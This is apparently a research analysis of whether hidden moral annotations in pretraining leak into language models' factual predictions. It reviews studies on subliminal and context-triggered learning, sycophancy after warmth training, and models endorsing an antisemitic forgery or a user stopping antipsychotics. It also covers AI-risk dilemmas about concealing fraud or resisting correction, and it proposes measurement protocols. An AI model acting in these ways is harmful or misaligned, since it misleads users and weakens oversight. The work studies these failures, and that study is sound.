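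Subliminal learning can depend on context to the same degree. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model under a system prompt naming ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned the wolf in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under the default Qwen prompt. When training used an empty system prompt, the tokens that mark turns in the conversation served as the cue, and switching on the trained add-on at those tokens alone restored the preference.

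The control is imprecise. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompts, which tell the model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable, to keep it from spreading. After training, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompts in form could trigger the behaviour even when they had the opposite meaning.

A simple formula shows how that could work. Let m be 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise, let s be how closely the text resembles a reflection, and let the comment-writing features switch on with strength

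gate = 1 / (1 + e^−(8m + s − 4))

These numbers are invented. The gate is 0.98 after a marker, even if s is 0, and 0.02 in a plain news report. It is 0.27 in an unmarked column full of first-person moral argument, where s = 3, which is close to the 0.3 in the two-weight example, where a column like Robert Reich's partly activated the annotation weight.

### Whether a marker is enough

Whether comments and text share a feature depends largely on whether sharing makes the text harder to predict. If training on comments makes the model overpredict bloodshed in war reports, the text loss rises, and later batches push the model either to correct the feature or to use it only after a marker. If the text loss barely changes, later batches do little to correct the feature or limit its use. Large errors on common kinds of text should therefore be temporary, while small errors, or errors on rare kinds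 of text, could last.

The recipe trains a model on this far more than the fine-tuning experiments did. Over 99% of the tokens that count toward the loss are ordinary text, compared with the 10% of harmless data that kept GPT-4o's misaligned answers rare on plain questions. The marker is a dedicated token that never occurs in web pages, so it is a clearer cue than fish. The marker will probably keep the model from inserting moral comments into ordinary documents, and keep most of the commentator's opinions out of text that doesn't resemble commentary.

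The marker can't separate everything, because it comes too late in the document. In the experiments with system prompts, the cue came before the question, so it could influence how the model processed every word that followed. In an annotated document, the marker comes after the prefix, so the prefix's hidden states can't depend on it. If training on reflections changes how the model encodes a war report, the change therefore applies to all similar war reports, annotated or not. The marker can't prevent this, although the model can learn to disregard the change when it predicts the text.

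The marker also does not protect people who ask the finished assistant factual questions, because it opens every assistant turn. The features the model learned for moral comment are then fully available while it answers a question about a drug or a militia. The developers want the assistant's values to change there, but not its accuracy. Training for warmth has been found to reduce accuracy in other assistants.

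## What visible value training does to factual answers and forecasts

Most developers who train values into a model leave the value text visible. They fine-tune the assistant on the kind of answers they want, or they add documents about good behaviour to the training data. Several teams have checked what this does to a model's factual answers and predictions, and their results suggest what to look for after training on hidden annotations. If errors rise, the model may have lost the fact, or it may still have it but give a different answer in some situations.

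### Warm assistants

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and assistants and rewrote the assistant's replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the result. The training set was small, with 3,667 pairs of messages according to an earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

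The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, but it reached 11 when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat and the warm model agrees.

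Most of this looks like a change in what the models say rather than in what they know. All five kept their scores on school mathematics, and four kept their scores on MMLU, while the smallest lost 8.6 points. A more telling experiment in the preprint gave two of the original models an instruction to be warm, without any training. Their errors also rose, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so it can't have erased any facts. However, the instruction had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning, and tact doesn't obviously explain extra mistakes on plain trivia questions, so some loss of recall remains possible.

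Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so the damage doesn't come from fine-tuning in general or from just any change of tone. Reflections are brief, sober and often critical, so they resemble the cold replies more than the warm ones, which is mildly reassuring. Still, a standard knowledge test could miss errors of this kind in an annotated assistant. A better test would include conversations where the true answer is unwelcome, such as one with a user who hopes a useless treatment will save a relative.

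### Truth and political slant

Training a model only for truthfulness can also give it political leanings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several popular truthfulness datasets. A reward model scores answers so that a developer can train another model to give high-scoring ones. The reward models trained on these datasets tended to lean left politically. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

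This result shows that training a reward model on truth can shift its political preferences, perhaps because the datasets themselves link the two. A reward model only gives scores, so the result doesn't show a change in any model's factual knowledge or its willingness to state facts. Leakage from value annotations would run in the opposite direction, from values to judgements of truth, but shared features could carry influence either way.

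*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on professional text in which any political slant was incidental. Their answers also shifted in unrelated areas, by 25% to 90% as much as after training on deliberately slanted economics text. Some of the answers concerned facts. A model trained on applied economics with a right-leaning slant wrote that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". Another, trained to promote supplements, approved of the decision to stop taking antipsychotics by a user who was reporting delusions. These are single open-ended answers, so they are evidence of what the models would assert, not of what they would predict in a neutral document. The constitution behind the reflections also covers governance and power, so a political slant in the generator's comments could spread in a similar way.

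### Predicting text after preference training

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo from before and after this training. The later versions were worse at predicting the next token on all nine text collections, which included web pages, news and even conversations with assistants. The gap generally remained when both versions received further training on each collection.

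*Predicting vs. Acting* proposes that this is a trade-off between writing long, coherent answers and predicting other people's documents. To keep a long answer coherent, a model must be able to predict roughly what it will write later, so it keeps to predictable text. Predicting other people's documents requires it to preserve all the uncertainty in them. The preference-trained models often produced the same long passages in the same order when they answered one prompt a hundred times. While writing, they gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models.

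An average loss doesn't show whether a model lost facts or only became worse at matching other writers' styles. The trade-off should also be weaker with hidden annotations, at least during pretraining, because the annotated models are still trained to predict ordinary text, whereas preference training stops rewarding that. The problem could return when developers turn the annotated model into an assistant.

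These models had become overconfident only about their own writing. On human-written text, they were slightly less certain than the original models. Testing an annotated model for the same overconfidence would therefore require both kinds of text.

### Predicting what people will do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) later tested how well models predict people's choices, in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They used 10,050 real decisions from games that last several rounds. They gave each model the rules and history of a game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has only been pretrained, and its aligned version, which has also been post-trained. The table counts how often the base or the aligned model's probabilities correlated better with what people did,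 excluding pairs that failed basic quality checks.

| Game | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |

The base models still won by five to one when both models received identical plain prompts. In bargaining and price negotiation, they still won 105 to 3 when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do. The aligned models' tendency to answer for themselves therefore doesn't fully explain why they did worse.

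The result reverses in simpler settings. Aligned models did better on single-round games, on choices between lotteries, and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards how people ought to behave, whether fairly or rationally. The pull helps where people roughly behave that way and hurts once they start to bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

Correlation ignores constant errors, so a model that overestimated cooperation by 20 points in every round would score as well as one without that error. The aligned models must therefore have misjudged which situations lead people to cooperate or refuse. These scores can't show whether the models also overestimated cooperation on average.

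In these games the predictions themselves changed, and rewording the prompt didn't restore them. This is the post-training result that most resembles predictive leakage. Forecasting how a militia will respond to a broken ceasefire depends on the same kind of history of slights and reprisals that the aligned models handled badly. But post-training teaches far more than values, and the comparison can't isolate which part of it made the predictions worse.

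### Probabilities that don't add up

Post-training also changes the probabilities that a model states in words. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. But the formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it measures coherence more than optimism, by how far the two answers are from summing to 100%. A model that gave a coin toss a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero. One that gave 60% to both would count as optimistic by 20 points, though it favours neither outcome.

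On that reading, comparing models before and after post-training is still informative. The table shows the average sum of the two answers for some of the eleven pairs.

| Model | Sum before post-training | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |

Post-training lowered the sum in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, so a test for leakage should measure shifts in both directions. The figures for two of the Llama base models are less certain because about 40% of their answers were unusable.

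When a scenario stated the probability, the 16 finished assistants in the main comparison repeated it correctly. The distortion arose only when a model had to work out a probability itself, which points to a change in judgement rather than in known facts. Cho and Koshiyama used invented scenarios with no outcomes, so they can't say whether post-training made any forecast more or less accurate. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, requires events with known outcomes.

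### Value documents in pretraining and midtraining

Post-training starts from a finished model, whereas reflections are present from early in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, about 1% of which came from synthetic documents, such as news stories and lectures, in which an AI system faces a temptation and behaves well. These documents are not masked, so the models learn from them as they do from any other text. The table gives test scores after post-training, in per cent.

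| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in the last 9% | Added in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: academic knowledge | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| PopQA: factual recall | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| ARC-Easy: school science | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| PIQA: physical common sense | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| Average of all seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

MMLU scores fell by 6 points in both late versions, though Tice and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Scores on PopQA, the most direct test of recall, hardly changed, but at 11% they had little room to fall. Each version was trained only once, and the version with documents throughout also received its data in a different order, so chance could account for several points. It is also unclear whether the models lost any facts, because they were tested after post-training and a model can score lower by handling questions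 differently.

The models' predictions about AI systems changed much more. Before post-training, the model with added documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of the team's test scenarios, down from 45%. On scenarios from a textbook, for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. For a model that has only learned to continue text, this choice is a prediction about how an AI assistant will act. Tice and colleagues want the model to fulfil that prediction. As a forecast about other AI systems, it is only as accurate as the invented stories in the added documents. Value text written as ordinary documents can change a model's predictions by describing new events, whereas a reflection comments on events already in the text.

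OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, another on stories about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. Afterwards, they did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on competitive programming.

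This is some evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but the behavioural effects had mostly faded by then. When tested as agents, all three models had about the same average alignment. They may therefore have kept their capabilities because little of the midtraining survived, and the results don't show what the models were like before reasoning training. OpenAI did not report text loss or forecasting accuracy.

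### Visible verdicts in an invented world

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues could test factual answers directly because they had made up the facts. They invented a set of drugs and outcomes, including harmful outcomes, and trained models with 135 million weights on sentences about which drug causes which outcome. They classify a question as dangerous if it asks which drug would cause a particular harm. All other questions are legitimate, including those that ask what harm a given drug causes.

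A model trained on all the text answered 73.46% of legitimate questions correctly. With the dangerous sentences removed and a visible safety verdict after each segment, accuracy was 75.00%. When Li and colleagues instead removed every mention of a harmful outcome, accuracy fell to 53.89%. This last model lacked relevant facts because it had never read about harmful effects, the subject of one of the three kinds of legitimate question. If the three kinds were equally common and equally hard, getting every question of one kind wrong would lower accuracy from 73.46% to 49%.

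The verdicts don't seem to have damaged factual recall in this world. The 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that they improved it, since the two models also trained on different text. The verdicts had little opportunity to interfere with facts because, unlike some reflections, they contain no comment on whether a segment is true.

Li and colleagues' larger models, trained on real web text, show a small shift in how they classify responses. One model learned to write verdicts only in post-training, and the other learned in pretraining too. The second flagged 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the first, but the share of flagged responses that were actually unsafe fell from 98% to 95%. It was slightly more likely to classify a response as unsafe, with no sign of a loss in factual knowledge. A similar tendency in an annotated model could make it predict too much violence in a war report.

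### Comments as evidence about a source

A comment that questions an article could affect how much the model learns from similar articles. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated the underlying effect with made-up names. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on statements that a name such as "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, and separate documents contained questions and answers about the same names. The answers always agreed with statements that began with the first string and never with those that began with the second, so the strings worked like labels for a reliable and an unreliable source.

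In the second stage, the model saw statements about new names, with the same two strings but no questions. It then answered questions about the new names better if the statement had come with the reliable string. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. Training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of statement, so the model had learned to reproduce both equally well but relied more on the statements with the reliable string. When the string matched a statement's reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether the particular statement fitted its questions.

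This result is the clearest case here of a change in what a model treats as true, because the model had no social reason to withhold an answer. Either it stored the unreliable statements less well or it had learned not to retrieve them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that gradients from statements and their matching questions were better aligned when the statements carried the reliable string, which may be part of the mechanism.

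A visible comment could act like one of the strings. If a reflection expressed doubt about a medical website and was visible to the model during the rest of the article, the model might learn less from that text. The mask prevents this, but the website's name or writing style could have the same effect. In the experiment, the evidence against the unreliable source came from separate documents that never mentioned it. Reflections could provide the same kind of evidence. If they regularly cast doubt on pages that sell supplements, the model might learn less from all such pages, including those without reflections. This would be an improvement where the doubts are justified, but the model would also discount any true claims on those pages.

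It is hard to judge how likely this is in practice. The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, which the annotated models have, and it weakened as batches grew. It also appeared only when the famous person's name came last. On one kind of question, statements with a new string did better than those with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain. All their data were artificial. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant beliefs in models and reported that a source's apparent reliability made little difference. A reflection also follows a marker, so the model may not treat it as evidence about the same facts.

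### Why visible training sets no upper limit

The effects of visible value text don't set an upper limit on the effects of hidden text. Hiding a comment closes one route of influence, but this can increase the total effect if that route was opposing another. Suppose that training on comments about danger changes the weights so that the model expects violence in 3 more of every 100 war reports, and that reading a comment that calls for restraint makes it expect violence in 2 fewer. A model that can read the comment will be off by 1 in 100, and one that can't will be off by 3.

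The amount of training differs as well. Ibrahim and colleagues used a few thousand replies, and OpenAI used 340 million tokens of stories. The larger annotated model trained on 2.7 billion tokens of reflections, spread over the whole of pretraining, while the features it uses to predict text were still forming. But it also trained on ordinary prediction throughout, which most of the fine-tuned models did not. The larger amount and earlier timing would tend to strengthen any effect on world modelling, and the ordinary prediction would tend to weaken it, so nobody can use a result from one setting to set a limit for the other.

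Visible value training may also have effects that these studies missed, because many of the tests were coarse. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and a loss of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. It also wouldn't detect a shift confined to forecasts about armed groups. To measure how much the mask helps, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on the comments with the mask, another on the same comments without it, and a third on text without comments, then compare them.

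## What the models trained with hidden annotations show

Minder and colleagues have trained two of those three models, one with hidden comments and one with none. They report no run in which the comments were visible from the rest of the document, so their results can't show how much leakage the mask prevents. The results do give some evidence of how much gets past it, most of it indirect, because the team designed its tests to check whether the finished assistant behaves well.

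### Five matched runs

At each of the two sizes, the team trained five models from the same corpus.

| Run | Main part of pretraining | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No reflections | Ordinary text |
| Filtered | No reflections, and no loss on harmful documents | The same |
| Throughout | Reflections in about 10% of documents | The same |
| Late | No reflections | All annotated documents return, with loss only on their reflections |
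| Both | Reflections in about 10% of documents | As in Late |

Throughout and Vanilla are the closest to twin models. All five models then received the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. The Qwen model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations. Its prompt included the constitution, so the answers cite the constitution's articles and contain first-person reflections.

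Among the finished 3-billion-weight assistants, Throughout and Both did best on a test of the constitution and on moral dilemmas about AI. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. All three annotated models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to extract harmful answers) better than the two unannotated ones, and Late resisted them at least as well as Throughout did. These effects were intended, so they don't count as leakage by themselves.

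### General ability

Before post-training, the team gave every model nine standard tests of academic knowledge, school science, physical and social common sense, trivia and arithmetic. Scores were broadly similar at both sizes, except for a small drop in Late and Both at 3 billion weights. Minder and colleagues report no such drop for Throughout. This result is the best available evidence that hidden comments don't cause a large, general loss of knowledge.

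A local loss could easily go unnoticed. For the average of k tests, Minder and colleagues calculate the standard error as

standard error of the average = √(Σ se²) / k

Suppose each of the nine tests has a standard error of 1 point. The average then has a standard error of 0.33 points, and two models' averages have to differ by about 0.9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If training on comments lowered a model's score by 5 points on one test and didn't change the others, its average would fall by only 0.56 points, which would not be significant.

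The subject matter of the nine tests is also a problem. TriviaQA comes closest to plain factual recall, and none of the tests includes questions about whether a doubtful treatment works or how an armed group will behave. If facts with an evaluative side are more vulnerable, as Cho and colleagues' results suggest, these tests mostly don't cover the facts most at risk.

### Why the late models lost some ability

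Minder and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this drop, chance and competition for capacity. But the late stage also changed how the models trained on ordinary text, which could have lowered their scores regardless of what the comments said.

Normally, the last tenth of training is a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero while the model continues training on the usual mix of text. In Late and Both, the team replaced the cooldown with a longer stage, which it describes inconsistently. According to the appendix, the loss applies only to reflections. But according to the main text, the team mixed reflections into the stage, and the loss in Late applies to exactly the same tokens as in Throughout, which would require loss on ordinary text as well.

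The number of training windows helps settle this. A full run of the larger model has 254,313 steps of 960 windows, and 19.4% of those windows, or 47.3 million, hold an annotated document. (The team annotated 51.4 million, but padding counts towards the 500-billion-token budget, so the run ends before it reaches them all.) According to its model card, dlab-spp's *mt-3b-base*, the finished Late model, branches off from Vanilla at step 225,000. The steps after that point would have included 22.7 million windows of unannotated text.

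| Millions of windows | 1.7 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated documents in a full run | 9.5 | 47.3 |
| Unannotated text in the replaced steps | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| Sum | 14.0 | 70.0 |
| Actual length of the late stage | 14.0 | 70.0 |

The left column assumes that the smaller model branched off at step 45,000, a round number just before its cooldown would have begun. Under that assumption, the sums match at both sizes, so the late stage seems to contain every annotated document from a full run plus the unannotated text that the model would otherwise have missed. There would be little reason to include so much unannotated text without training on it, so the main text is probably right.

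Even on that reading, the late stage differs from a normal cooldown in several ways. The replaced steps would also have trained the model on the text of about 5.5 million documents from the annotated set. In the late stage, those documents carry loss only on their reflections, so the model misses about 5.7 billion tokens of text, or 11% of what it would have learned from in those steps. A batch now has about 311 windows of unannotated text instead of 774, which makes the text gradient noisier. The learning rate also takes 72,895 steps to reach zero instead of 25,431. Reflections make up about 5% of the tokens that carry loss. (Counting all 51.4 million annotated documents would give 7%, but a run doesn't reach them all.)

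Any of these changes could slightly reduce ability without the persona taking up any capacity. But the smaller models showed no drop after the same kind of stage, though a weaker model has less ability to lose. If the appendix is right and the loss was computed only on reflections, the larger models were trained only to write comments throughout their final stage. The two-weight example suggests that this would do much more damage than mixed training, so a drop this small would be surprising.

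### Moral questions before post-training

The most direct evidence on leakage comes from testing the pretrained models in plain text, without the marker. An ideal learner would answer the tests the same way whether or not it had trained on reflections.

The first test, ConstitutionEval, has 678 scenarios. Each has four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution, which the model doesn't see. In one scenario, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. The right answer is to share the data on landfill savings. One wrong answer is to hang door tags urging people not to be the only household that doesn't take part.

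The finished models chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, so the team presents each question four times, rotating the options, and scores an option as

score = Σ log p(the letter that labels this option), summed over the four rotations

Each option appears once under each letter, so a model's preference for a letter cancels out. At the end of pretraining, Throughout scored 52.1% and Vanilla 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 217 hardest questions, all the models scored close to chance.

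The gap of 2.8 points amounts to 19 questions. Its p-value is 0.23, so if the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. For such comparisons, the team uses McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 19 with that p-value implies roughly 240 such questions, of which Throughout got about 130 right and Vanilla about 110. From these counts, the 95% interval for the gap is about −2 to +7 points.

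The two models differ on more than a third of the questions, even though their totals are close. The reflections could have a large effect that mostly cancels out in the totals, or the differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. A second Vanilla run from a different random start would help distinguish these explanations, but the team trained only one Vanilla model.

The second test uses AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of two-choice dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. In one, an AI system discovers that someone has fabricated the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and it must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Minder and colleagues had two AI reviewers check the collection's risk labels. The reviewers found only 42.8% of them clearly correct, so the team kept only the dilemmas with those labels. The models ranked in the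 same order when the discarded dilemmas were included.

Before post-training, Throughout chose the misaligned option less often than Vanilla at every checkpoint, by 3.9 points on average and by 2.8 at the last one. This consistency is some evidence of an effect, but the checkpoints come from a single run of each model, so a chance difference that arose early could persist through all the later ones.

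The Both model changed much more. Its rate of misaligned choices fell from 67.1% to 56.9% during the late stage, before any post-training, while the same stage had little effect on the Late model. This is the strongest sign of value leakage in the study. It also fits poorly with the two-weight example, in which late comments disturb a model most if it has never trained on comments before. Early training may have built features that the late stage could strengthen, but nobody has tested that.

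These shifts concern values more than world modelling. The prompts address the reader as "you" and ask which action to take, so they resemble requests to an assistant even without the marker. A model might respond to them partly as the commentator and still continue a war report exactly as Vanilla would. Finding predictive leakage would require asking what the people in a scenario will do rather than what they should do.

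### The gaps after post-training

After post-training, the gaps are much larger. On ConstitutionEval, Throughout scored 66.7% and Vanilla 55.2%, and on the dilemmas Throughout chose the misaligned option 18.2 points less often. These figures combine leakage with persona binding, because the finished assistant answers after the marker and post-training taught it to answer in the commentator's style. Even a model with no leakage could show the full gap. Subtracting the earlier gap wouldn't isolate the effect of binding, because the two rounds of tests used different prompts and post-training can change how a model uses whatever had leaked.

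When the team post-trained the models on the same questions with the original answers, which don't mention the constitution, Throughout lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. This gives some idea of how much depends on binding. If the reflections had changed the model's moral judgement in every context, some of that advantage should have survived, although ordinary post-training might have overwritten it.

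The marker mattered less than the answers. Post-training with a different token at the start of the assistant's turn changed the results only slightly. In another test, the team replaced the finished models' conversation format with five plain exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant". Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed, but Throughout and Both kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, so by that stage the values no longer depended on the exact marker. The word "Assistant" still cues the same role, though, so the test doesn't show that the values had spread to ordinary documents.

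Another experiment tested whether the assistant could use something it had learned only from reflections. The team removed every post-training example that cited a given article, trained on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the Throughout model still cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate. It never cited one of the five, article 6.2 on democratic norms, which the reflections rarely mention. The Vanilla model never cited any of the five, since it had no way to learn which number belonged to which principle.

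This is good evidence that knowledge from the reflections reaches the assistant, but not that it leaks into unmarked text, because the marker was present. A test for leakage would check whether the pretrained model ever cites an article in the middle of an unmarked news report, and Minder and colleagues don't report one.

The assistant's values also shifted unevenly. Throughout improved most on dilemmas about deception, power-seeking, privacy and gaming a metric, but Vanilla made the fewest misaligned choices on dilemmas about resisting human correction. The constitution has articles on people's autonomy and on limiting concentrated power, and a model could conceivably apply these to itself, though the team doesn't explain the result.

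### What changing the comments did

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with different versions of the recipe and tested each after post-training. The standard Throughout model scored 37% on ConstitutionEval, Both 36%, Filtered 30%, Late 28% and Vanilla 26%. Guessing would score 25%, so a variant had little room to do worse than Vanilla.

Writing the comments in the third person removed most of the benefit and left the score close to Vanilla's. The comparison is closely controlled, because the generator wrote both versions of each comment together and was told to give them the same substance and citations. In *reflection sample 2k*, for example, the third-person comment on the Vitez report raises the same concern about the same rockets as the first-person one. If the values had spread through general features, grammatical person shouldn't matter so much, so the model seems to have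 learned them as the outlook of a particular speaker.

That is mildly reassuring about leakage, but the test covers only the assistant. Most news reports and reference articles use the third person, so third-person comments might affect ordinary text more and help the assistant less. The team published no measure of text prediction for any of the variants.

Replacing the moral comments with short summaries also gave a score near Vanilla's, so the benefit doesn't come merely from adding well-written synthetic text. Moving the comments to the end of the document clearly lowered the score too. This fits the team's hypothesis about random placement, although the result concerns the assistant's choices, not how the model encodes the text.

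Another variant, which trained on the reflections but had no loss on the text of harmful documents, also scored close to Vanilla. The missing text alone doesn't explain this, because Filtered had no loss on those documents either and scored slightly above Vanilla. Learning to predict harmful text therefore seems to help a model learn from the comments on it. This is some evidence that the two tasks share features, since a model that kept them entirely separate would have gained little. However, leakage is influence from comments to text, and this result shows influence from text to comments.

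### What the experiments leave out

Minder and colleagues report no comparison of how Throughout and Vanilla predict ordinary text, either as a difference in loss or as a KL divergence. The nearest thing is a detail from a check on their scoring method. On 60 questions from ConstitutionEval, the finished Vanilla model gave the four answer letters a combined probability of 0.857, while Throughout gave them 0.599 and put the rest on other ways of starting an answer. Treating this as a choice between "a letter" and "anything else" gives

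0.857 × ln(0.857 / 0.599) + 0.143 × ln(0.143 / 0.401) ≈ 0.16 nats

The average KL divergence from Vanilla to Throughout at that token is at least this large, because ignoring the differences within each group cannot increase it. Two models with similar scores on general ability can therefore differ considerably in their next-token predictions. But this figure comes from finished assistants answering after the marker, so it doesn't measure how their predictions for a news report differ. EPFL DLAB has released the pretraining checkpoints at both sizes, so other researchers could compare those predictions.

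The team also didn't test the models' factual beliefs about the subjects the reflections discuss, or ask the models to forecast events. A change in what a model believes about daratumumab, for instance, wouldn't have affected any published score.

The published confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The 18.2-point gap after post-training is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 2.8-point gaps before post-training could well be due to chance.

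On the dilemmas, the advantage of Throughout over Vanilla after post-training grew from 2.2 points in the smaller model to 18.2 in the larger one. The larger model also trained on about five times as many reflections, so the increase may be due to size, the extra reflections, or both. A small effect on text prediction at 1.7 billion weights would therefore be a poor guide to the effect in larger models.

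Minder and colleagues had planned a more direct test of belief. They prepared 60,000 canary documents and planted them in the training data to look for their effects later. Some describe invented scientific worlds, and others contain unique trigger phrases, with reflections attached to varying proportions of each kind. At the scheduled mixing rate, a full run of the larger model would include about 28,000 of them. The team released the documents with the rest of the data but never ran the evaluations, and no published follow-up seems to have done so by early December 2026.

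## How leakage could be measured

Anyone can download the published checkpoints, run Throughout and Vanilla on the same unannotated text, and compare their predictions. This needs no new training, but a difference wouldn't prove leakage, because two models trained with the same recipe also differ in their predictions. Stronger evidence requires several training runs, comments with different content, and tests of the facts and forecasts that moral comments are most likely to change.

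Researchers already measure KL divergence between models, repeat runs with new random seeds, and test whether a model believes facts planted in its training data. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to study hidden annotations. The protocol's comments with opposite values are a proposal, as are its tests on unwelcome facts, forecasts, fictional characters and doubted findings.

### Comparing predictions token by token

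The basic measurement uses documents that neither model has trained on, with no marker or comment. At each position, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the divergence there is

KL at position t = Σ_v p_twin(v) log( p_twin(v) / p_annotated(v) )

where both probabilities depend on the same earlier text. The average over all positions is a figure in nats per token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, use the same measure to compare runs that differ only in their seed. For annotated models it needs one adjustment. Their vocabulary includes the marker, which Vanilla's lacks, so the experimenter should drop any token that the two models don't share and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one.

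Two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions, so comparing average losses, though simpler, could miss leakage. Suppose only two words could come next in each of two war reports. The twin gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 in one report and 0.2 in the other, and the annotated model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.15 nats, but the divergence between their predictions is 0.22 nats in one report and 0.19 in the other.

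In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a checkpoint of a model with 77 million weights, made a copy with slightly altered weights (a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵), and continued training both on identical batches. When they started from a sensitive checkpoint, the two copies disagreed after 200 steps about the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions, although their loss was nearly the same. In one comparison, 28 of 200 answers to physical common-sense questions changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Many predictions are close to ties, so a small shift can change the top choice with little effect on loss.

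### Shifts concentrated in a few tokens

An average divergence also doesn't show where the change is. An average of 0.002 nats per token could mean a small shift everywhere, such as 50% becoming 53%, or a divergence of 2 nats on one token in a thousand and none on the rest. A divergence of 2 nats is enough to lower an outcome's probability from 90% in the twin to about 8% in the annotated model. If those tokens state whether a militia attacked, the model's picture of wars has changed a great deal.

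An experimenter should therefore report what share of the total divergence comes from the most affected 0.1% of tokens, and look at which tokens they are. A heavy tail alone is not evidence of leakage, because changing the random seed also produces one. In the examples that Fehlauer and colleagues list, the divergence between seeds ranges from 0.01 to 2.87, with 0.41 in the middle. Rare words and content words diverge more than common words and function words. The experimenter should therefore compare the tail between an annotated model and its twin with the tail between two twins, for the same kinds of word.

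This measurement also requires a lot of text. Fehlauer and colleagues used 4,662 tokens, which is enough to estimate an average, but a kind of token that occurs once in a thousand would appear only about five times in a sample that size. It would appear about 10,000 times in ten million tokens.

### The noise floor

The divergence between runs that differ only by chance is the noise floor. Starting the annotated model and its twin from the same weights doesn't remove it. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Reflections appear in about a fifth of the training windows from the start, so they disturb the run when it is most sensitive. Some of the resulting difference would therefore have followed from any disturbance,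 regardless of the values in the reflections.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured the floor for a Pythia model with 410 million weights. The divergence between finished runs with different seeds was 0.11 to 0.12 bits per byte of text. At about four bytes per token, that is

0.11 × 0.693 × 4 ≈ 0.3 nats per token

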